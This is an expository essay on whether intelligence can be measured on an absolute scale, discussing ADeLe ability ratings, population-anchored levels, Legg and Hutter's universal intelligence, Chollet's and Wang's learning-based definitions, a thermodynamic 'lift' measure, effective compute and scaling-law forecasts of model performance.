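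These experiments measure how often each species solves particular problems. The results can be used to rank species on each problem, but they don't show how far apart the species are. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an animal may be frightened of the apparatus or not hungry. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates, since each apparent difference might have some such explanation. Few of his colleagues fully agreed, but refuting him would have required testing each species while varying every condition that might have held it back.

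### Profiles instead of a single score

In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argued for universal psychometrics, a single science of measurement covering people, animals, machines and combinations of them. He told Inverse that the goal for machines was a cognitive profile, with separate readings for different abilities. He didn't want to give every creature an IQ. With profiles, researchers can show that a bat is better than a person at one thing and worse at another without deciding which is more intelligent.

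He had earlier helped to propose a test that people, animals and machines could all take. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games* describes a series of tasks that get harder or easier as the subject succeeds or fails, with rewards for good performance, such as food for an ape or a number for a program. When he and his colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011, people did about as well as a basic learning algorithm. The people were obviously more capable in general, so the tasks must have left out most of the abilities that made them more capable.

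A shared test also needs a measure of difficulty that, unlike the Epoch index's, doesn't depend on who takes the test. Hernández-Orallo and others have since tried to work out difficulty from the task itself.

### Eighteen ratings for every task

Their method, ADeLe, is the subject of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. The name stands for "annotated demand levels". A rubric, or written marking guide, describes how much of a given ability a task demands, from 0 for none to 5+ for very high. There are 18 rubrics:

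- Eleven cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds.
- Five cover areas of knowledge. Levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, a first degree and graduate study.
- Two cover other things that make a task harder. "Atypicality" is how unusual the task is, which matters because a model may have memorised common ones. "Volume" rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

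The volume scale exists because test designers often make a test harder by adding more questions of the same kind. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

In one of the preprint's examples, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The task is to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. This task might be level 4 for understanding other minds, because Sally has a false belief, but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

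People would need years to rate thousands of questions this way, so Zhou and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o. They gave it each scale's rubric with three examples per level, and it rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and then agreed on the levels. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the agreed levels, which compares only their order, ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the scales and averaged 0.86. GPT-4o and the people therefore had good agreement about which questions demand more. But the correlation would be perfect even if GPT-4o had rated every question one level too high, so it doesn't confirm the levels themselves.

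The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. A civil service examination that was supposed to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales. Some tests of reasoning about time had questions of nearly equal difficulty, so they could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one.

### Reading off an ability

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues use only the questions whose demand for that knowledge is at least as high as any other demand. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 questions qualified and the ability was 4.3.

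Its average score on those questions was 62 per cent. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower the average to below 40 per cent, but would not change the success rate at each level or the ability of 4.3. The ability figure also doesn't depend on which other models take the test. In both respects, it resembles a temperature more closely than a benchmark score or an Epoch index value does.

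Zhou and colleagues measured 15 models from three families. Models with more parameters scored higher on knowledge, though extra size helped only slightly among the largest. Models trained to reason step by step scored higher on logic and mathematics, as one would expect, and also on picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The last result rests on only about 300 questions.

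Readings above 5 deserve more caution. The battery had very few questions at the top level, and the best models still solved many of them, so the curve had not fallen to 50 per cent. To make it fall, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight in the fit. If they had put the point at level 10 or 40, the highest ability estimates would probably have been different.

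### Predicting success on new questions

A scale is more useful if it predicts something. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from the 19 numbers whether the model would solve a question. They compared it with two programs that worked from the question's wording. One used standard numerical codes for the words, and the other was a language model trained for this task.

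The first measure, AUROC, shows how well each program told successes from failures. It is the chance that the program gave a 
randomly chosen question the model solved a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen question it failed. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The second measure, calibration error, is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates. If a program predicts 70 per cent for a batch of questions and the model solves 66 per cent, the gap is 4 percentage points.

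| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word codes | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1 point) | 0.81 (3 points) | 0.84 (4 points) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2 points) | 0.74 (5 points) | 0.79 (8 points) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (4 points) | 0.48 (11 points) | 0.69 (12 points) |

The numbers are averages weighted towards the stronger models, with calibration error in brackets. On familiar tasks, the ratings distinguished successes from failures only as well as the trained language model did, though the program that used them took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. The ratings were clearly better on new benchmarks, where prediction matters most.

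That lead was much smaller for the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o against 0.74 for the trained language model, but only 0.71 against 0.70 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested. The researchers blame a shortage of very hard questions, which is plausible since o1 solved 84 per cent of the battery. Today's models are far stronger than o1, so the method needs harder questions to be informative about them. The ratings were still much better calibrated for o1, with an error of 1.5 points against the trained model's 9.5.

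The predictions also do little to show that the levels are equally spaced, because an ordinal scale would have worked just as well. The program was a random forest, which makes predictions using a series of tests, such as whether the logic level is above 3. If we renamed levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the program could test whether the level was above 9 and make exactly the same predictions.

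Some traits that affect success don't fit this kind of scale, because having more of them isn't always better. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious chooser and a very reckless one both pick badly. They replaced the rising curve with one on which success is highest in the middle. For language models, combining such tendencies with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. The same probably applies to animals, since a timid raven may fail a test that a bolder one with the same ability passes.

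### Marking the scale with the world's population

Levels on different rubrics are comparable only if level 3 in logic is as demanding as level 3 in attention. Zhou and colleagues tried to ensure this with the rule of thumb that about one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 task, one in a hundred a level 3 task, and so on.

The rule is only a rough one. It implies that only about one person in a thousand should solve a level 4 task, but most five-year-olds can solve the paper's own example of such a task, which is to say where Sally will look for her marble.

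Peter Romero and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ADeLe, tested the levels against human results in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They define a task's level as

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would solve the task and B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. If everyone can solve a task, its level is 0. If 1 per cent can, its level is 2 when B is 10, because 10 × 10 = 100. When B is 3, the same task is at about level 4.2, because 3 multiplied by itself 4.2 times is about 100. (This puts tasks one level lower than the rule of thumb does, but the steps are the same.)

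Nobody has tested a random sample of everyone alive. The researchers used questions from five sources, including PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and the UK Biobank, a health study of British adults who were 40 to 69 when they joined. They then asked language models to convert each group's success rate into one for the whole world. For example, 19 per cent of the PISA pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models had to estimate what that figure would be if the sample included people who never went to school, people who left decades ago and people with dementia. There is no observed value to check the resulting estimate of p against.

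The researchers could check a similar conversion. They gave the models the success rate of one group, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. We can compare the errors with those from simply assuming that everyone does as well as the group:

| Test | Average error of the five models' estimates | Average error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
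| ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles | 3 to 4 points | 7 points |
| PISA | 9 to 11 points | not given |
| TIMSS, school mathematics and science | 12 to 16 points | 13 points |

The language models helped on the puzzles, but on TIMSS three of the five did worse than no adjustment, and all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was about 0.59 for pupils in the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02, no better than chance, for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

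Romero and colleagues reply that this proves the method isn't "randomly brittle", since it fails predictably as cultural distance grows. That is useful to know, but it doesn't make the estimates reliable, because most of the world's people live outside the countries where the method works.

The models also disagreed about the world as a whole. On 57 TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' actual results by 9 points on average. Those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points, so they must have been more than 30 points away from DeepSeek's on average. When B is 10, a question is at level 0.3 if a model estimates that 50 per cent of people could solve it, and at level 1 if the estimate is 10 per cent.

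### How much rarer is the next level?

To find B for a given rubric, Romero and colleagues plot the estimated difficulty of the questions against the level that the rubric gives them, and fit a straight line through the average at each level. If each step up the rubric makes success ten times rarer, B is 10. They found very different values. The last two columns below follow from the formula and a world population of 8.2 billion:

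| Rubric | B | How much rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 | Level that one person in the world would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | about a million times | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 times | 8 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 times | 14 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 times | 41 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5 times | 99 |

If these values are roughly right, a profile that shows a model at level 4 in both attention and spatial reasoning is misleading, because far fewer people reach level 4 in attention than in spatial reasoning. For understanding other minds, the line sloped downwards, so people apparently found the questions with higher ratings easier. The researchers attributed this to having too few questions. Each line was also fitted to at most five averages, and the fit ranged from excellent to very poor.

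These corrections make the original levels look doubtful, but they don't provide reliable new ones, because every value of B depends on the language models' guesses about the world's population.

### Twice the level, twice the demand?

ADeLe's developers say its scales are ratio scales, so a task at level 6 should be twice as demanding as a task at level 3. By this they mean that doubling the level halves the logarithm of the odds of success. But that doesn't match the curve they use to measure ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 and the curve has a slope of 1. At level 2, the logarithm of its odds is 2, which means 88 per cent success. Doubling the level to 4 should halve the logarithm to 1, which means 73 per cent success, but a model with an ability of 4 by definition succeeds at level 4 only 50 per cent of the time.

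As with the Epoch index, the logistic curve can't determine where zero is. The rubrics define zero as the level of a task that doesn't require the ability. This definition is sensible, but a system that fails most level 0 tasks would need an ability below zero, which a ratio scale doesn't allow.

Romero's formula has a better claim. Its zero means that everyone succeeds, and its levels add, as the lengths of two joined rods do, when the skills involved are unrelated. Suppose one person in a hundred can solve a certain crossword and one in a hundred can juggle five balls. With B at 10, both tasks are at level 2. If the two skills are unrelated, one person in 10,000 can do both, which is level 4.

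However, the skills that tests measure are usually related. If two algebra problems are each at level 2 and exactly the same people can solve both, the pair together is still at level 2. Even when the levels do add, they measure how few people can do a task, which isn't the same as how difficult it is. About a million people speak Estonian, so without a correction for language, "What colour is snow?" in Estonian is at about level 3.9, although Estonian toddlers and language models can answer it.

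Other ways of turning rarity into numbers fit the data equally well, and nothing about the people or the tasks shows which is right. For example, IQs of 115, 130 and 145 are equally spaced, and about 16, 2.3 and 0.13 per cent of people score higher. Tasks that only the people above each score could solve would be at levels 0.8, 1.6 and 2.9 when B is 10, so the second step would be about 1.5 times as large as the first.

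Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that measuring people on a scale made from people is circular. They answer that we could make the average human foot a unit of length and then measure feet with it. The analogy supports the choice of unit, but it doesn't show that each step between levels is the same amount of ability.

The choice of reference group also affects the proportions between levels, not just the unit. The researchers acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with severe dementia, which makes "human level" easier for a machine to reach. Suppose 1 per cent of everyone can solve a hard problem and 60 per cent can solve an easy one. Among adults alone, the figures might be 1.5 and 80 per cent. With B at 10, the hard problem drops from level 2 to 1.82 and the easy one from 0.22 to 0.10. The gap between them shrinks slightly, whereas changing from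 feet to metres would have left all the proportions the same.

### Above the best human and below the worst

A scale anchored to human performance cannot directly rank tasks that nobody can do. For all such tasks, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level, whether the task is just beyond the best mathematician or far beyond anyone who will ever live. Chess ratings don't have this problem, because programs stronger than any person can play each other.

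ADeLe's rubrics could in principle go higher, since they describe the task rather than the people who solve it. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, running from 5 to 10+, for tasks that the first set rates 5+. Thermometer makers had a similar problem above mercury's boiling point, and they joined scales by using two instruments over a range where both worked. The two sets of rubrics would meet only at the top of the first set, where questions are few and raters have the least experience. The raters, whether people or language models, would also have to recognise how demanding a task is without being able to do it.

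Neither ADeLe nor Romero's study placed an animal on these scales. Researchers have used ADeLe to measure 15 language models. Romero and colleagues used people's results to calibrate the scale, and suggest that later work could place particular groups of people on it. According to the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the list of abilities draws partly on research into animal minds, but the current rubrics cover only written tasks, so a chimpanzee couldn't take the test.

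Other researchers have given machines tests like those used on animals. In the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena, programs have to find food behind barriers and remember where it disappeared, as animals do in laboratories. Children given the same tasks have beaten the programs on many of the harder ones. Someone could rate such tasks with suitable rubrics and give real versions to ravens or apes. But measuring Llama's ability in natural science took thousands of questions, and an animal would learn from even a few hundred trials, so its ability would change during the measurement.

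Anchoring the levels to people would also make them a poor measure of animals. Nearly every adult can reach round a transparent tube. If 99 per cent of people can do one such task and 90 per cent can do another, their levels are 0.004 and 0.05 when B is 10, so large differences between species could all fall within a twentieth of a level. Bats can catch a moth in the dark by its echo, but no person can, so that task would have an infinite level.

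## Could a theory of intelligence supply an absolute scale?

A scale calibrated against the world's population depends on that population, much as an early thermometer's scale depended on mercury. Thomson used a theory of ideal engines to define temperature without reference to mercury. Researchers have proposed several theories that might make a similar definition possible for intelligence. A scale based on one of these theories would be absolute if its readings didn't depend on the instrument or substance used to take them.

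### Every environment a computer can simulate

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that favours no species or culture. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Anyone who picked the environments would favour the abilities they happened to value, so Legg and Hutter included every environment that a computer could simulate:

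Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, and Σ means that we add up the results for all of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, up to a maximum of 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a few lines of code can print them, but a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

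There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

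Some of the results seem sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can do only one fairly complex task. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher because it could pick up simple patterns in many environments. Legg and Hutter aren't sure how a person would compare with such learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

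The weights also mean that equal steps on the scale can correspond to very different practical gains. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. An agent could become the best chess player in the world without visibly changing its score, unless what it learned also helped in simpler environments.

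### A different computer, a different ranking

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess environment could be a one-line program. Universal intelligence therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised general-purpose computer that runs all the programs.

Suppose agent A gets the full reward in environment 1 and none elsewhere, while agent B gets the full reward in environment 2 and none elsewhere. If the reference machine needs 2 bits to describe environment 1 and 5 bits to describe environment 2, A's intelligence score is 2⁻², or 0.25, and B's is 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031. On a machine that needs 5 bits for environment 1 and 2 bits for environment 2, the scores are reversed, so B scores eight times as high as A even though neither agent has changed.

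In other uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. A 100-bit translator changes a million-bit description by no more than 0.01 per cent. But universal intelligence uses the description length as an exponent when weighting environments, so 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

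In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the choice of reference machine can change a score. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, which gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine. If AIXI's first action is to go left, their method can produce another machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where going left ends all reward and any other first move brings full reward forever. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while a program that can only go right scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any program a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

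A bad reference machine can also make AIXI itself behave stupidly, because AIXI uses the machine to judge which environments are likely before it has seen any evidence. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI expect permanent punishment if it ever departs from a certain routine. As long as the routine brings some reward, AIXI never takes the risk, so it never discovers that the threat is empty. If the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the routine is right a third of the time, AIXI will keep following it even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

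Leike and Hutter say that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but they expected it to make little difference among simple machines, at least for highly intelligent agents. It is hard, however, to say which machines are simple. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave someone to choose the standard, as Leike also points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Even then, a short translator in one direction gives little protection, because the machine that traps AIXI in a routine may need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

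Markus Müller tried to find natural machines without choosing a standard. He considered moving at random from one machine to another, with a move more likely when the translator is short. If the moves settled into a stable pattern, the machines visited most often could reasonably be called natural, but no stable pattern exists.

Universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine, much as Regnault's air thermometer depended on the choice of gas, which Thomson criticised. Regnault's successors could remove that dependence because different gases behave more alike as their pressure falls. Nobody has found a similar limit at which all reference machines give the same results.

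### From a definition to a test

Universal intelligence is also hard to measure in practice because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested generating programs at random, using each one as an environment and weighting the agent's results by the programs' lengths. Another option was to work through the programs from shortest to longest, resetting the agent each time so that it couldn't learn the order. Legg and Joel Veness later developed an approximation for testing real agents, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

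*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes a possible replacement for Kolmogorov complexity, devised by the mathematician Leonid Levin. This measure adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With logarithms to base 2, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 20, while a 15-bit program that runs for 8 steps has a complexity of 18. A computer can find the lowest value because it can stop checking any program that has run too long. But the result still depends on the reference machine, which now determines the number of steps as well as the number of bits.

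### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzles, defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Wang, 2022, *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*). He argued against measuring skill alone, because developers with enough training data can train a system to almost any level of skill at a task.

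The definition also accounts for priors (what the system knows before it starts), experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test differs from that practice). Roughly, the score for a task is the skill reached, multiplied by the generalisation difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience.

To use this formula, someone has to express priors and experience in the same unit. Suppose Anna learns to play a card game well in 5 rounds and Ben takes 50. Anna seems ten times as efficient, but she has played similar games for years. If that background is worth 45 rounds, each of them needed the equivalent of 50 and they are equally efficient. If it is worth 95, Anna needed 100 and Ben is twice as efficient. Chollet's formal version measures priors and experience by the lengths of programs, so it needs a reference machine too. Someone also has to choose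 the scope of tasks.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to avoid this problem by requiring only very basic knowledge, such as how to count and recognise objects, so that all solvers would start with the same priors. In the original version, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid.

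The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it still measures skill. Nobody divides it by the amount of text a language model has read or the number of practice puzzles its developers gave it. A high score is good evidence that a system can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, but it doesn't show how efficiently the system acquired that ability. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness.

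Wang agrees with Chollet about learning but thinks the ARC puzzles are too specific because they are entirely visual. They would be a poor test of a bat or of NARS, Wang's own reasoning system. He proposes testing a system repeatedly and measuring how fast its score rises. A fixed program can be very skilled, but its score never rises, so Wang wouldn't call it intelligent.

However, a rate of improvement requires a scale with equal intervals. Suppose one system goes from 20 to 40 points in a week and another goes from 60 to 75. The first gained more, 20 points to 15. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, squaring them is equally valid, and then the second gained more, 2,025 points to 1,200. So measuring learning instead of skill still requires a scale of skill.

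Wang doesn't expect intelligence to have a natural unit. He thinks that people can sometimes compare two systems without being able to measure either, and that even the comparison makes sense only if the systems' designers mean roughly the same thing by intelligence. At most, he would offer a percentage, so that a system more intelligent than 80 per cent of the systems compared with it would have an "IQ" of 80. That score could change if the list of systems changed.

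### Making unlikely things happen

A more recent proposal, *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026), takes its ideas directly from physics. It defines intelligence by how much a system raises the probability of valid outcomes that would otherwise be rare. Validity depends on the subject, and might mean making sense for a sentence or staying alive for a living thing.

Suppose an unheated room would stay between 19 and 21 °C on only 1 winter night in 100. With a thermostat, it does so on 90. Chattopadhyay's measure, which he calls lift, is the increase in probability divided by the original probability:

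lift = (0.90 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 89

In a better insulated house, the unheated room might stay in that range on 10 nights in 100. If the same thermostat again keeps the room there on 90 nights, its lift is only 8. Lift therefore depends on both the system and the baseline, which is what would have happened without the system.

This dependence produces strange comparisons. A shuffled pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a machine that reliably sorts the pack into one particular order has a lift of about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Chattopadhyay's figure for an expert human writer is 5 × 10¹⁴. The card sorter scores higher because its target was rarer to begin with, not because it is more intelligent than the writer.

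Chattopadhyay also proves two theorems about a system's internal model, which he says must include the system itself. Suppose the model recognises 30 per cent of the rare, valid outcomes, weighted by their original probabilities, and the system can make each of those at most 101 times as likely. Its lift then can't exceed 30, which is 30 per cent of 100. If instead the model recognises all the rare, valid outcomes and the system can make each at least 101 times as likely, it can achieve a lift of at least 100. Both results describe what the system could achieve inside its own simulation. They don't establish whether it could do the same in the real world.

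The limit of 30 also depends on the assumption that outcomes the model doesn't recognise never become more likely. This assumption doesn't hold for many systems. For example, a thermostat makes pipes more likely to stay intact, although nothing in it represents pipes. The proofs also don't show that a system has to model itself, because they use only the set of outcomes the system picks out, however it does so.

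Almost none of Chattopadhyay's example values come from measurements of the systems themselves:

| System | Lift | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gas left to itself | 0 | The definition |
| Simple controller | 1 to 99 | An assumed effect on the outcome |
| GPT-5 writing a sentence | 6 × 10¹³ | The human figure, adjusted for the predictability of GPT-5's prose |
| Expert human writing a sentence | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Estimated numbers of sentences |
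| Maxwell's demon | about 10³¹⁴⁶ | A law of physics, assuming perfect success |

For the human writer, Chattopadhyay starts with an estimate of 5 × 10²¹ possible English sentences. He then assumes that 10 million of them are outstanding (2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each) and that an expert writer always produces one of these. He divides the first number by the second to get 5 × 10¹⁴, without measuring how well people actually write.

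For GPT-5, he did measure how hard it is to predict the next letter in long prose. The average was 0.74 bits per letter or space, compared with 0.77 for 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. Over a 100-character sentence, the difference adds up to 3 bits, so he set GPT-5's lift eight times lower than the human figure.

Unpredictability is a poor stand-in for good writing, however. By the same formula, an author whose prose measured 0.80 bits would be eight times as likely as the expert to produce an outstanding sentence. Since the expert always succeeds, that author's probability of success would be 800 per cent, which is impossible. Chattopadhyay does warn that the estimate is rough and leaves out a correction he hasn't measured.

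He argues that measurement requires choosing a baseline, a standard of validity and a level of detail, so having to choose them isn't a defect. That is reasonable for comparing two controllers in the same room, where an experimenter can switch both off and record the baseline. But a room and a sentence have no common baseline, so lift isn't an absolute scale for comparing thermostats with writers.

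### Is there a Carnot engine for learning?

One critic of existing AI scales has suggested that effective compute might be the beginning of something like Carnot's theory. A model's effective compute is the computing power a standard training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new method reaches a certain loss with 10²⁴ operations and the standard method would have needed 10²⁵, the new model's effective compute is 10²⁵ operations, and the new method is ten times as efficient.

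The suggestion has some appeal because a count of operations has a true zero, and the scaling laws that relate computing power to loss are among the most regular findings in AI. Carnot showed that no engine can get more than a certain amount of work from a given amount of heat. If someone could similarly prove the minimum computing power needed to reach a given loss, developers would know how close their methods were to the best possible, which is what Kelly wants from a theory of intelligence.

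But this would rank training methods by efficiency, not models by ability. Suppose a small model is trained with 10²² operations at 80 per cent of the ideal efficiency, and a large one with 10²⁶ at 8 per cent. The small model's method is ten times as efficient, but the large model has had the equivalent of 1,000 times as much training at ideal efficiency and is probably far more capable. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition for a similar reason. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

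One could instead use the equivalent amount of ideal training as the scale. This would rank models by loss, but the distances between them would be differences in training compute, and a model that takes twice as much compute to train isn't necessarily twice as able. Thomson could turn efficiency into temperature because an ideal engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it runs between, but the compute needed to train a model also depends on the text it has to predict.

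Until someone finds the ideal method, effective compute also depends on which method is the standard, much as a temperature reading can depend on whether the thermometer uses mercury or alcohol. Suppose an old method needs 10²² operations to match model X and 10²⁵ to match model Y, so Y has 1,000 times as much effective compute. A newer method might be 3 times as efficient at X's level and 30 times as efficient at Y's. With the newer method as the standard, Y has only 100 times as much.

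### Will AI repeat the history of the thermometer?

The critic who suggested effective compute hopes that measurement and theory will improve each other in AI, as they did for temperature, but gives several reasons to doubt it. The most serious is that AI has few reference points that are independent of researchers. Ice melts at the same temperature whatever thermometer makers do, whereas researchers design benchmarks to distinguish current models and replace those benchmarks when models solve nearly everything. Laboratories could use frozen models as reference points, but a frozen model is something a company happened to make, like the platinum bar that once defined the metre. It could help laboratories agree on measurements, but it would not show that the steps between models are equal.

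The critic also points out that measures of AI such as the Epoch index and time horizons differ in shape, whereas mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed by only a few degrees. This objection seems weaker, because Thomson's two absolute scales also differed in shape and he could convert either into the other. A conversion that kept changing would be more worrying, with new models having much longer horizons than old ones with the same index.

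People also disagree much more about AI than they did about hot and cold. One user may find a new AI model brilliant while another finds it useless. But early thermoscopes had to match people's judgement only in clear cases, such as fire and snow, and AI has clear cases too.

The main reason for hope is that AI systems are unusually good subjects for experiments. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times, by resetting it after each attempt or running identical copies, whereas a person would remember the question or get tired. Researchers can also change one part of a model and leave the rest alone, which would raise much harder moral questions with a person or an animal.

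Researchers could test whether one number per model is enough by bringing three models to the same index value in different ways, giving one more parameters, another more training data and the third more time to reason. If all three then did equally well on many kinds of new task, one number could describe their capability, just as temperature describes how hot both a cup of tea and a bath are. If the model with more data consistently did better at history and the one with more time did better at mathematics, describing capability would take at least two numbers. The second result seems more likely, because models with similar index values already differ considerably in programming and mathematics.

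Developers of the most capable models usually keep their parameters private, so outsiders would have to do most of this work on models whose parameters are public. Even good experiments may not be enough. Regnault still had to choose a gas for his thermometer after his experiments, and it took a theory of engines to make that choice unnecessary.

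## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

Without a theory like Carnot's, developers have to predict a large model's results by experiment. They train a series of small models in the same way, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they plan to build. The curve can show the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) or its score on a particular task. Forecasts of loss are often accurate even when the large model uses vastly more computing power than the small ones, but forecasts of task scores work for some tasks and fail badly for others.

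### How loss falls with computing power

A scaling law is the formula for such a curve. For loss, a common version is

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. L₀ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, because even a perfect model couldn't guess every next word. The constants a and b come from the small models.

Suppose the small models give L₀ = 1.6, a = 800 and b = 0.15. Each hundredfold increase in computing power then halves the part of the loss above 1.6:

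| Operations in training | Part above L₀ | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual next piece of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 10²² | 0.4 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 17% |

The last column, e^(−loss), gives loss a definite meaning. A loss of zero would mean the model predicted every next word correctly and with certainty. Loss is therefore on a ratio scale, though it is always measured on a particular body of text.

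The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run.

Forecasts for the Delphi models, an open series built for studying scaling, show how much the choice of formula matters. The series has 81 small models and seven larger ones. The largest was trained with 333 times as much computing power as any of the 81. According to *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecast for the larger models was off by 0.018 on average, which changes the typical probability in the last column above by about 2 per cent of its value. A standard formula fitted to the same small models was off by 0.149, or about 16 per cent.

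Percentage errors can make a forecast look better than it is. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists predicted the losses of five models of particle collisions, the largest trained with over 100 times the computing power of any model used to make the predictions. No forecast was off by more than 0.7 per cent. But all five losses lay between 0.758 and 0.786, so the worst error, about 0.005, was nearly a fifth of the difference between the weakest model and the strongest.

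### From loss to a finished task

A model's loss doesn't show whether it can write a working program, which is what most people want to know. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large improvement in one subject may hardly affect it. Suppose mathematics makes up 1 per cent of the text. If the loss on mathematics falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, the average falls by only 0.01, less than the error in the Delphi team's forecast.

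*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that two models with nearly the same loss can have quite different abilities. Loss corresponds more closely to ability when the models learn from the same data, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this correspondence then holds even across models with different designs.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that models of several sizes, trained in several ways, fell on a single curve when the researchers plotted results against loss. For hard tasks such as mathematics and programming, however, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer instead of its success rate, because the smaller models almost never produced the correct answer. The curve shows that this probability follows loss, but it does not show when a model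 will start solving the problems.

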